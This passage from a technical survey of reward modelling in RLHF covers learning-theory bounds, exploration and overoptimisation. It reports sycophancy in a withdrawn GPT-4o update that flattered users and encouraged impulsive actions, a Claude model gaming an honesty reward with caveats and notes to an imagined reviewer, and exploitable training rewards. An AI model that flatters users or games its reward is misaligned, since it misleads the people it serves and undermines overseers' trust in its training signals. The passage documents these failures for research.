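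Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. With β at 0.0001, raising one response's reward by 0.001 makes it about 22,000 times as likely under the best policy. Actual training stops well short of that optimum, but small changes in the reward can still lead to a different policy, so the rounds aren't guaranteed to converge.

Even a stable reward model may be wrong about responses that its policy never writes. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), comparisons of current responses reveal ranking errors that fixed data does not, but these comparisons are still limited by what the policy produces. Good responses that the reward model underrates therefore tend to be missing from the samples in every round. Choosing prompts by score does not solve this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production loop for engaging chatbots, selects live users' prompts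 whose responses get low or widely varying scores. This rule finds prompts where the policy is weak according to the reward model, which may not be the prompts where the reward model is wrong.

The usual loop searches passively, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out, because it relies on the randomness in the policy's own responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a method called VPO that searches more actively. It chooses the reward function r that minimises

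loss on all comparisons so far − α · J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest value any policy could reach if r were correct, and α sets the strength of this term. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, VPO prefers one that gives a high score to something nobody has judged. The policy then writes it, and people find out whether it deserves the score. The method measures J* relative to a fixed policy. Otherwise the learner could raise it by adding a constant to every reward, which comparisons cannot rule out.

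VPO risks false positives by design, whereas taking the lowest score from several reward models avoids them. VPO's approach is reasonable while people are still judging the results, but it would be a bad way to train the policy that users will receive.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

New feedback can also make a reward worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

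OpenAI trains such updates with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

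This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, while the user ratings score it 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the user ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

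OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions.

The rollout ended on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the behaviour without requiring the policy to unlearn it, as a restart did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

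Restoring the old version did not correct the reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future launches over such behaviour even when user trials looked good. It did not report retraining a reward model on examples of flattery. The ratings were up to date because they came from real users of the current model, but collecting more of them would have strengthened the error.

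### Reward errors found during training in 2026

OpenAI took several months to trace a stranger error, in which its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

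To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This test resembles the one that uses edited pairs to detect length bias, except that OpenAI found its pairs among existing outputs, which could have differed in other ways too. Still, the same preference across so many datasets is hard to explain by chance.

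The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI says that such habits can spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. In March 2026 it retired the personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the model kept the habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it.

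This complicates the advice to keep all old data. A model trained to imitate past responses learns their quirks along with their merits. If the faulty reward model did not supply the labels, using the same responses in comparisons is safer, because the new reward model learns only how they rank against each other. Developers who correct a reward model therefore also need to check the data it has already labelled or selected.

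*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a problem that Anthropic caught during the reinforcement learning of its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept piling up disclaimers and caveats, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments (tasks with their own scoring rules) and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits.

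Finding such errors became harder as Anthropic built environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. Some faults still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic later said that monitoring and reducing this kind of exploitation become harder as models advance.

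## Whether bounds based on the number of hypotheses apply to neural reward models

A developer who has retrained a reward model several times would like to know how many more corrections it needs. Concept learning provides bounds on this number for small hypothesis spaces. For the 59,050 conjunctions, the halving bound was 15 mistakes and the PAC bound was 280 random examples. The proofs use only the number of hypotheses, so they also hold for a neural network, but the bounds they give are too large to be useful.

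### The number of possible responses

Neither bound includes the number of possible responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can write 128,000^1,000, or about 10^5107, different responses of 1,000 tokens. But if people reject an answer exactly when it exceeds some limit between 1 and 1,000 words, the learner has only 1,000 hypotheses. It makes at most 9 mistakes and needs about 200 random examples.

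The number of responses matters only if the learner has to treat each one as a separate case. If any response could be good or bad regardless of all the others, there would be 2^(10^5107) hypotheses. Judging some responses would then reveal nothing about the rest, as with the 2^1,024 possible rules over ten features. A reward model's accuracy on new text therefore depends on limits on the functions that training can produce, or on a tendency to pick some of those functions over others.

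### Counting the functions of a network

A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. Each setting of the bits gives one function, so the network can compute at most 2^(1.28 × 10^11) functions. Each function ranks every pair of responses, so the bounds apply to comparisons if we count a wrongly ranked pair as an error.

The halving algorithm could then make up to 128 billion mistakes. For random comparisons, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the PAC formula gives

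m = (1.28 × 10^11 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 1.8 × 10^12

Everyone on Earth would have to judge more than 200 pairs to supply 1.8 trillion comparisons. The larger of the two datasets that Pathmanathan and Huang used to test REFORM had 75,077 training pairs, and the formula requires about 24 million times as many. The formula also assumes that every label is correct. If some are wrong, and the developer wants every function's error rate on the sample to be within five percentage points of its true rate, the required number of comparisons rises to about 18 trillion.

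Solving the formula for the error rate with 75,077 comparisons gives about 1.2 million, but no error rate can exceed 1. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true but rules nothing out. For comparisons, even a guarantee of at most 50% error would be useless, because a coin toss does as well.

The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but fewer may be enough in practice, so a vacuous bound does not show that learning fails. Pathmanathan and Huang's ordinary reward model correctly ranked 68.75% of 512 unseen pairs from the larger dataset, which is modest but much better than guessing.

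A random test like this also gives a guarantee that holds for a network of any size. With 512 pairs, we can be 95% confident that this model's accuracy on similar pairs is at least 63%. But a developer can't use the test to work out in advance how many comparisons to collect.

The count is so loose partly because many settings of the bits compute the same function. For example, if a layer has 4,096 interchangeable hidden units, reordering them doesn't change the function. But removing those duplicates saves only about 43,000 bits per layer, which is negligible beside 128 billion. A more important reason is that the formula gives equal weight to every function in the space, including those that training would hardly ever produce. One such function might rank all the training pairs correctly and nearly all other pairs backwards.

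The VC dimension does not help much. It is at most log₂|H|, which is 128 billion for this network. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that such measures grow with the number of parameters and often give trivial bounds for modern language models.

A better learning algorithm would not solve the problem in the worst case either. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) constructs sets of inputs for which some network can produce each possible labelling. An adversary can present these inputs one at a time and declare every prediction wrong, and some network will still fit all the answers. If the network's first layer can separate inputs by very small margins, the number of forced mistakes can grow exponentially with the input dimension. Even with a large margin, it grows in proportion to the dimension. A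 smaller bound therefore requires further assumptions about the true function or the inputs.

### Training fewer parameters

A reward model learns most of its information about language in pretraining, before it is trained on any comparisons. If a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a small part, only the settings of that part count as hypotheses. The table applies the same PAC formula to four choices. The second and fourth rows assume a network with 200 weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096.

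| What the comparisons can change | Bits | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion parameters | 128 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Two vectors of 4,096 numbers per matrix | 26 million | 363 million |
| The 4,096 weights of a final layer | 65,536 | 909,000 |
| 16 numbers per matrix, each with five possible values | 7,430 | 103,000 |

The third row is a linear reward on fixed features, which scores a response by a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation. It ranks a pair by the weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. If the responses in each of 4,096 pairs differ in only one feature, and that feature is different for every pair, the learner can produce any set of rankings by choosing the sign of each weight. With any 4,097 pairs, at least one set of rankings is impossible, because the feature differences of at least one pair are a linear combination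 of the others. The VC dimension for comparisons is therefore 4,096, the number of features, and the VC version of the PAC bound gives about 245,000 comparisons, up to a constant factor.

This bound depends on the width of the representation rather than the size of the network. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the number of features ranges from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. By the same formula, these models need about 46,000 and 736,000 comparisons. GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B but only three times as many features, so it needs three times as many comparisons.

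These numbers are close to the sizes of real datasets, but they don't give a useful guarantee. With 75,077 error-free comparisons, a final layer of 4,096 weights that ranks them all correctly has a guaranteed error rate of at most 45%, slightly better than guessing. Developers also seldom train only the final layer. Liu and colleagues describe the usual practice as adding a new output layer and then training the whole network on the comparisons. This changes the features too, so the count goes back to 128 billion bits.

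If the features are frozen, no choice of final weights can reliably separate responses that the pretrained network represents almost identically. The bound assumes that some setting of the trainable weights ranks every pair correctly, which is less likely when there are fewer of them.

The methods in the other two rows change the network's internal weights, but only in restricted ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. In its smallest version, these are two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Even then, the bound still requires hundreds of millions of comparisons. TinyLoRA reduces the number of trained parameters further by fixing several random matrices in advance and training only the weights used to combine them. A developer can then control the change to a whole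 matrix with 16 numbers, or even one.

### Counting the bits of one trained model

PAC-Bayes compression bounds divide the allowed risk of error unequally among hypotheses, much as Angluin divided a 5% risk unequally among successive tests. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code for describing changes to the pretrained model. Changes with shorter descriptions get larger shares of the risk. If training ends in a model whose change takes C bits to describe, the guarantee depends on C, even if the training method could have reached far more complicated models.

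The bound in Zhu and colleagues' work has this form, apart from a small extra term for the randomness in generating text:

true accuracy ≥ accuracy on the sample − √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of training prompts. Zhu and colleagues used it to certify policies based on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They produced each policy in three steps:

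1. Train a teacher. Reinforcement learning adjusted a LoRA adapter of rank 64, which has far more parameters than the bound could allow.
2. Train a student. They used TinyLoRA to train a second copy of the model to imitate the teacher on text the student wrote itself.
3. Round the result. Each trained number of the student took one of only five values.

They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using between 438,908 and 2,544,390 training tasks in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the model before training and 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds no matter how coarsely they rounded the numbers, which agrees with the second row of the table.

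In mathematics, with 456,285 problems, the part of the penalty from generalising to new prompts was 7–8 points. By the formula, that corresponds to a change of roughly 6,500 to 8,500 bits, or about one kilobyte, in a model with 4 billion parameters. The parameter count was therefore a very poor measure of how much this training changed the model.

These models were policies, but the argument requires only a yes-or-no result for each random task, such as whether a reward model ranked a pair correctly. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on 75,077 comparisons with a change of 7,430 bits. The penalty would be 18.6 points, so if the model ranked 80% of the training pairs correctly, its guaranteed accuracy on similar pairs would be about 61%. If some labels were wrong, the figure would still be valid, but it would measure agreement with labels of the same quality. To reduce the penalty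 to 5 points, the developer would need about a million comparisons.

It is unclear whether a kilobyte would also be enough to learn human preferences. Zhu and colleagues' tasks have definite answers, and the pretrained model may already be able to reach many of them. Learning to prefer frank answers over flattering ones might require a similarly small adjustment, but learning the many exceptions in people's judgements might require a larger one.

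*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first useful bounds of this kind for language models, with up to about 800 million parameters. The bounds were better for larger models, because those models represented the data in a more compressed form. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that those bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. It extended useful bounds to models with 70 billion parameters by treating each token, instead of each document, as a data point. This method is hard to apply to reward models, because a comparison of two 1,000-token responses supplies a single label, whereas a language model has to predict every token of a document.

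*VRM* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly. Its reward model first infers hidden variables, such as how much each quality matters for the prompt, and then uses them to compute the score. *VRM* argues that training can shrink the bound's complexity term for this design, while the corresponding term for an ordinary reward model is fixed. A smaller term tightens the bound, but developers would have to calculate the bound for a trained model to know whether it guarantees better accuracy than random guessing.

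### The eluder dimension

PAC bounds, with or without compression, tolerate errors on rare inputs. A policy that searches for high scores may quickly find those inputs, so theorists who study learning by trial and error often use a different measure, the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how long a learner can keep encountering inputs whose values its earlier observations do not determine.

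Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it as follows. Let f* be the true function and ε a tolerance. We look for the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … such that for every xᵢ the hypothesis space contains some function fᵢ with

Σ over j < i of (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε²  and  |fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε

The function fᵢ closely matches the true function on all the earlier inputs but differs from it by more than ε on the next one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence, over all possible true functions and all tolerances of ε or more.

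The word limits show that the eluder dimension can be much larger than the other measures. Suppose the true limit is 1,000 words, and the learner sees approved answers of 2 words, 3 words, 4 words and so on. After a 400-word answer, a limit of 400 still fits every answer so far, but it wrongly rejects the next one. The sequence can continue for 999 steps, so the eluder dimension is 999, although the VC dimension is 1 and the halving algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes. The difference comes from the order of the answers. Starting with a 500-word answer would eliminate about half the limits at once, but a learner that sees only what its policy writes can't always choose the order.

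For a linear reward, the eluder dimension is small. Li and colleagues show that it grows in proportion to d log(R/ε), where d is the number of features and R limits the size of the weights. The second column of the table uses the upper bound from *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021), which has explicit constants.

The third column is for an only slightly more complicated function, a single rectified linear unit (ReLU). This common building block of neural networks computes a weighted sum plus a constant and replaces negative results with 0. Li and colleagues prove that its eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), a result Dong and colleagues found independently. In both columns, R is 1, ε is 0.1 and the inputs have length at most 1.

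| Number of features | Linear function, at most | One ReLU, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 338 | 98 |
| 20 | 674 | 9,537 |
| 100 | 3,367 | 8 × 10^19 |
| 4,096 | 138,000 | 10^815 |

The proof uses many points that are all some distance apart. For each point, there is a ReLU that gives a positive value there and 0 at all the others. If the true function is 0 everywhere, a learner that has observed 0 at a million of these points still can't rule out a positive value at the next one. This is true whatever order the points come in, so choosing questions well doesn't help. In Angluin's example, where people approve of exactly one combination of features, a learner that proposes single combinations has the same difficulty. For a reward model, the equivalent is a false positive confined to one narrow kind of text.

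A larger network that can represent a single ReLU has an eluder dimension at least as large as the ReLU's. A ReLU with 4,096 features has only 4,097 parameters, so at 16 bits each the PAC formula gives a bound of about 909,000 random comparisons. The two results are compatible because a ReLU that is positive only in one tiny region misranks few random pairs, so a learner can meet the PAC error target without checking that region. The eluder dimension still accounts for the region, because the learner can't rule out such a ReLU without checking there.

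The flat part of the ReLU causes the problem. If a function instead passes a weighted sum through a curve that always has some slope, the eluder dimension stays manageable, though the known upper bound grows with the square of the ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes. Some functions that are far from linear also have small eluder dimensions, such as rules that depend only on whether an even number of some chosen features is present. With 40 features, the eluder dimension of these rules is at most 40, although imitating them with a weighted sum passed through any rising curve takes more than a million dimensions.

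Even a linear reward has an infinite eluder dimension if people's choices contain no noise and the learner sees only which response won. In the earlier example, a point of accuracy was worth 1.8 points of brevity. The learner could see trades at ratios of 1.7, 1.79, 1.799 and so on, and each time some ratio that fits all the earlier answers would predict the next one wrongly. Noisy votes avoid this because people split almost evenly when two responses are nearly equally good, and the split shows how small the difference is.

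### What the eluder dimension guarantees for preferences

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use the eluder dimension to limit how often a learner has to consult people. Their method supplies rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons so far, and for each new response it takes these steps:

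1. Measure the disagreement. It finds how much the remaining reward functions differ about the gap between the new response and a fixed reference response.
2. If they nearly agree, return that gap as the reward without asking anyone.
3. If they do not, have people compare the two responses many times. Convert the share of votes into a gap, and drop the reward functions that no longer fit.

The eluder dimension limits how often the third step can happen. With high probability, the result is a policy whose expected reward is within a chosen distance of the best possible. The total number of comparisons grows as

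d² / (α² g²)

where d is the eluder dimension, g is the error in the reward that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate, and α is the shallowest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into vote shares. If gaps never exceed 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, α is about 0.2. If they reach 5, α falls to 0.007, and the method needs about 875 times as many comparisons, because vote shares near 100% reveal little about the size of a gap.

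Even for a linear reward, this formula gives 43 billion comparisons if we take d to be just 4,096, set g to 0.1 and ignore constants and logarithms. The PAC formula gives only 909,000, but its guarantee is weaker, since a low average error does not ensure a good policy. For a neural network, a developer would also have to estimate the disagreement from a small sample of networks, as HSBC did.

The bound for a second algorithm by Wang, Liu and Jin has d ln|H| in place of d², so it again depends on the logarithm of the number of reward functions, multiplied by the eluder dimension d.

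Kong and Yang (2023) prove a smaller bound in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, using yes-or-no labels on single actions. Their learner first explores without any reward, then asks about the cases where the reward functions that still fit the answers disagree most. The number of questions grows with the square of the dimension, but not as the developer asks for a better policy. For 4,096 linear features, it is about 17 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee requires that, on every question, people give the right answer noticeably more than half the time. An expert who is at least 80% reliable on every question meets this condition, but judgements of borderline responses do not.

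### Guarantees without the eluder dimension

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which limits how many unfamiliar responses it can seek out. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove that this can remove the eluder dimension from the bound altogether. Their learner simply fits a reward model to the comparisons so far and samples from the best policy for it under the penalty. Each new comparison sets one of that policy's responses against one from the starting policy. Over T rounds, the total loss relative to the best policy under the penalty is at most a constant times

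η e^(2η) · ln T · ln(|H|T/δ)

where η is 1/β if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With β at 0.5, the factor η e^(2η) is 109. But reward model scores often span a much wider range. If they span 10 points, converting them to a scale from 0 to 1 raises η from 2 to 20, and the factor becomes about 5 × 10^18. With a weak penalty, methods that deliberately try uncertain responses have better bounds, which again depend on the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang observed the same change in a simulation with direct feedback on rewards, using three prompts, three responses and five possible reward functions. The simple learner did better under strong and moderate penalties, and the exploring one did better under weak penalties.

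The bound also still includes ln|H|, which is 89 billion for the 8-billion-parameter network. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees an average loss below 1 only after about 300 trillion rounds, even with the factor of 109.

The error bound depends on the number of functions because the learner has to fit noisy votes. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that under the Bradley–Terry model, the squared errors in the fitted reward gaps add up to at most 2e ln(|H|/δ) over all the comparisons in the data, where |H| is the number of functions. For a final layer of 4,096 weights, the bound guarantees an average squared error of 0.01, or an error of about 0.1 in a typical gap, after about 25 million comparisons. For all 8 billion parameters, the same guarantee takes 48 trillion.

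### When the true reward is outside the hypothesis space

The guarantees based on the eluder dimension, the halving bound and the figure of 1.8 trillion comparisons all depend on realisability, the assumption that the true reward is one of the functions the learner can represent. The PAC bound for noisy labels and the compression bounds do not need this assumption. They limit the difference between a function's accuracy on the sample and its accuracy on similar data. But if the best function available ranks only 70% of pairs correctly, more data can't take the learner past 70%.

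Human preferences may not correspond to any reward function. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Any scores for these responses will contradict at least one of the majorities. Wang, Liu and Jin cite experiments that Tversky published in 1969, in which people's preferences were cyclic. A bigger network would not help, because it would still give each response a single number.

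The assumption about how rewards produce votes can fail as well. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that a learner that doesn't know this relationship may be unable to determine the best policy, even from only two candidates. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 88% prefer B to C, and 95% prefer A to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C, B and A are worth 0, 2 and 3 points. A different curve could produce the same votes from values of 0, 2 and 3.5, so collecting more votes would not show which values are right. If one policy always produces B, and another produces A 60% of the time and C otherwise, the first averages 2 points with either set of values. The second averages 1.8 with the Bradley–Terry values and 2.1 with the others, so which policy is better depends on the curve.

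When realisability fails, the remaining reward functions may all share an error. This is a particular problem for methods that ask questions only when those functions disagree. A smaller hypothesis space makes a shared error more likely, and a larger one weakens the bounds.

Some theory avoids choosing a fixed space by assuming only that the true reward is smooth, so that similar inputs have similar rewards, and letting the network grow with the data. Proving such results took some new work. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that standard results for deep networks don't carry over directly, since the same network has to score both responses in a pair. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the true reward lost by relying on the learned model shrinks with the number of comparisons N at the rate

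N^(−s / [(d + 2s)(3 − 2a)])

Here s measures the smoothness of the reward, d is the number of input dimensions, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when people's preferences are clearer. With s at 1 and a at 0.5, halving the loss takes 256 times as many comparisons with 2 dimensions and 17 million times as many with 10. If the reward is so smooth that s equals d, the factor is only 64. However, changing a single word can turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice, so human judgements of text are probably not that smooth unless the input is a representation that already separates such cases.

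Another option is to drop the reward function and learn the probability that one response beats another. The goal is to find a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the circular example, it picks A, B and C a third of the time each. Such a policy always exists, and Wang, Liu and Jin show how to find one with existing algorithms for two-player games. Wang, Hong and Wang also extend their bound to preferences of this kind, with e^(3η) in place of e^(2η). The bound still assumes that the true table of preferences belongs to a known set, and grows with the logarithm of that set's size.

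## Why a small average error does not protect against optimisation

Suppose a developer knows that a reward model correctly ranks 99.8% of random pairs of the starting policy's responses. This limits the average error on responses like those. But training and best-of-n sampling favour the responses with the highest scores, and the remaining errors may be concentrated among them.

### Choosing the best of n

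Return to the reward model whose highest scores go to a kind of bad response that makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's output, and suppose that it ranks good responses perfectly. It misranks a pair only when one response is good and the other bad, which is true of 0.2% of random pairs. A developer who checks 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of seeing no such error. Best-of-n sampling returns a bad response whenever at least one of the n draws is bad, which has a probability of

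1 − 0.999^n

A second, much less accurate reward model scores each response by its true quality plus random noise with the same variance as that quality, and ranks only 75% of pairs correctly. The table compares the two models, assuming that the quality of good responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that bad responses have a quality of −5.

| n | Chance that the 99.8% model picks a bad response | Average true quality, 99.8% model | Average true quality, 75% model |
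|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | −5.0 | 2.7 |

The more accurate model does better when few responses are drawn, but with 1,000 draws it does worse than picking a response at random. The less accurate model keeps improving because its errors are independent of response quality. Gao and colleagues prove that if true quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the true gain is a fixed share of the gain in score, here one half. True quality then never falls as the score rises. It did fall in their experiments, so real reward models must also make errors that are more harmful than this kind of noise.

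### Low error and high regret

Regret measures the harm done by a reward model's errors more directly than accuracy does. It is the average true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy chosen using the reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses regret to evaluate learned rewards.

A reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a response with a true reward of 0 makes up a share q of the data. If a reward model scores this response slightly above 1 and every other response correctly, its average error is barely more than q, yet a policy that maximises the score will always write this worst possible response. Almost every text that a language model could write has a tiny q, so this can happen at any average error a developer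 could realistically achieve.

The guarantee returns if the policy stays close enough to the data. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the data, leaving aside the constant that comparisons can't determine. Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy or the chosen policy writes any response more often than it appears in the data. Then

regret ≤ 2Cε

To see why, split the regret into three parts:

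1. The amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy. This is at most Cε.
2. The best policy's learned reward minus the chosen policy's. This is at most zero, because the chosen policy has the highest learned reward.
3. The amount by which the reward model overrates the chosen policy. This is also at most Cε.

If the data contain every possible response, regret therefore falls to zero as the average error does, but the error may have to be extremely small before regret is low. Best-of-n sampling makes a response at most n times as common, so it multiplies the average error by at most n. A KL penalty allows much larger factors. If scores span 10 points and the penalty weight β is 0.5, the best policy under the penalty can make a response up to e^20, or 485 million, times as common. The same three-part argument applies if the penalty counts as part of the reward, but the argument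 then guarantees a regret below 1 point only if the average error is below about a billionth of a point.

### Coverage and pessimism with a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao work out these conditions for a linear reward with d known features, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs is at most

c √[ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ]

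where n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, and γ is smaller when reward gaps can be larger. (The full bound has a small extra term for when the comparisons leave some weights undetermined.) Four times as many comparisons halve the limit on the error. But this is still an average over the compared pairs, and they prove that the regret need not shrink with it.

The proof uses four responses with two abstract features. For example, one feature could be that a response invents a source, worth −1 point, and the other that it is friendly, worth 0.1 points.

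| Response | Invents a source | Friendly | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C. Although B is worse than C by 1 point, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 27% chance that the person picks B. If the person does, the fitted reward gives a positive weight to inventing a source. A and B then score above C and D, and the policy loses at least 1 point. More comparisons of A and B don't help, because both contain an invented source. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that the average regret is at least 0.1 however many comparisons the learner has.

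Their remedy is pessimism. The learner considers every set of weights within the error bound and judges each policy by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. This is the same as subtracting a penalty from the fitted reward, proportional to

√(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)

where u is the difference between the policy's average features and those of a reference response, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs, with z the feature difference within each pair. Das and colleagues use almost the same expression to choose questions. There a large value is a reason to ask people about a response, and here it is a reason to avoid the response.

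With C as the reference, the pessimistic learner applies a small penalty to D, because many comparisons measure the value of friendliness, and a large penalty to A and B, because only one vote concerns invented sources. Given enough comparisons, the learner picks D, and its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In general, the pessimistic learner's regret is at most a constant times the error bound above times √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u) for the best policy. The square root measures coverage, or how well the comparisons represent what that policy writes. Only the best policy's coverage matters because pessimistic values are lower limits, so with high probability the learner does not overrate the policy it chooses. The third part of the regret split is then at most zero, leaving only the risk that the learner underrates the best policy. The plain estimate would need good coverage of every policy that training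 might choose.

If the data do not cover the best policy, the same bound holds relative to any policy they do cover. A pessimistic learner can therefore match the best well-covered behaviour but may never try something better. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The result is harder to apply to a neural network, because the paper's error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that does not shrink with more data, and the pessimistic calculation may be impossible to carry out exactly. The paper suggests that a KL penalty has a similar effect in practice, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

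### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before true quality declines. Their curves give the gain in gold reward as a function of d, which here stands for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the early rate of improvement, and β sets the damage from optimising further (β is not the KL penalty coefficient). With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 after 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and falls to zero at 16 nats. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

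Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is weak evidence of what is safe for the other.

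*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not show that the logarithmic term is needed.

The decline does not show up in the learned reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 draws. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave the responses it selected higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but a gold model scored those responses lowest.

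### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

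σ √( 2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K holds however much the learner knows. The limit from M arises because the comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a learner can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of m independent draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

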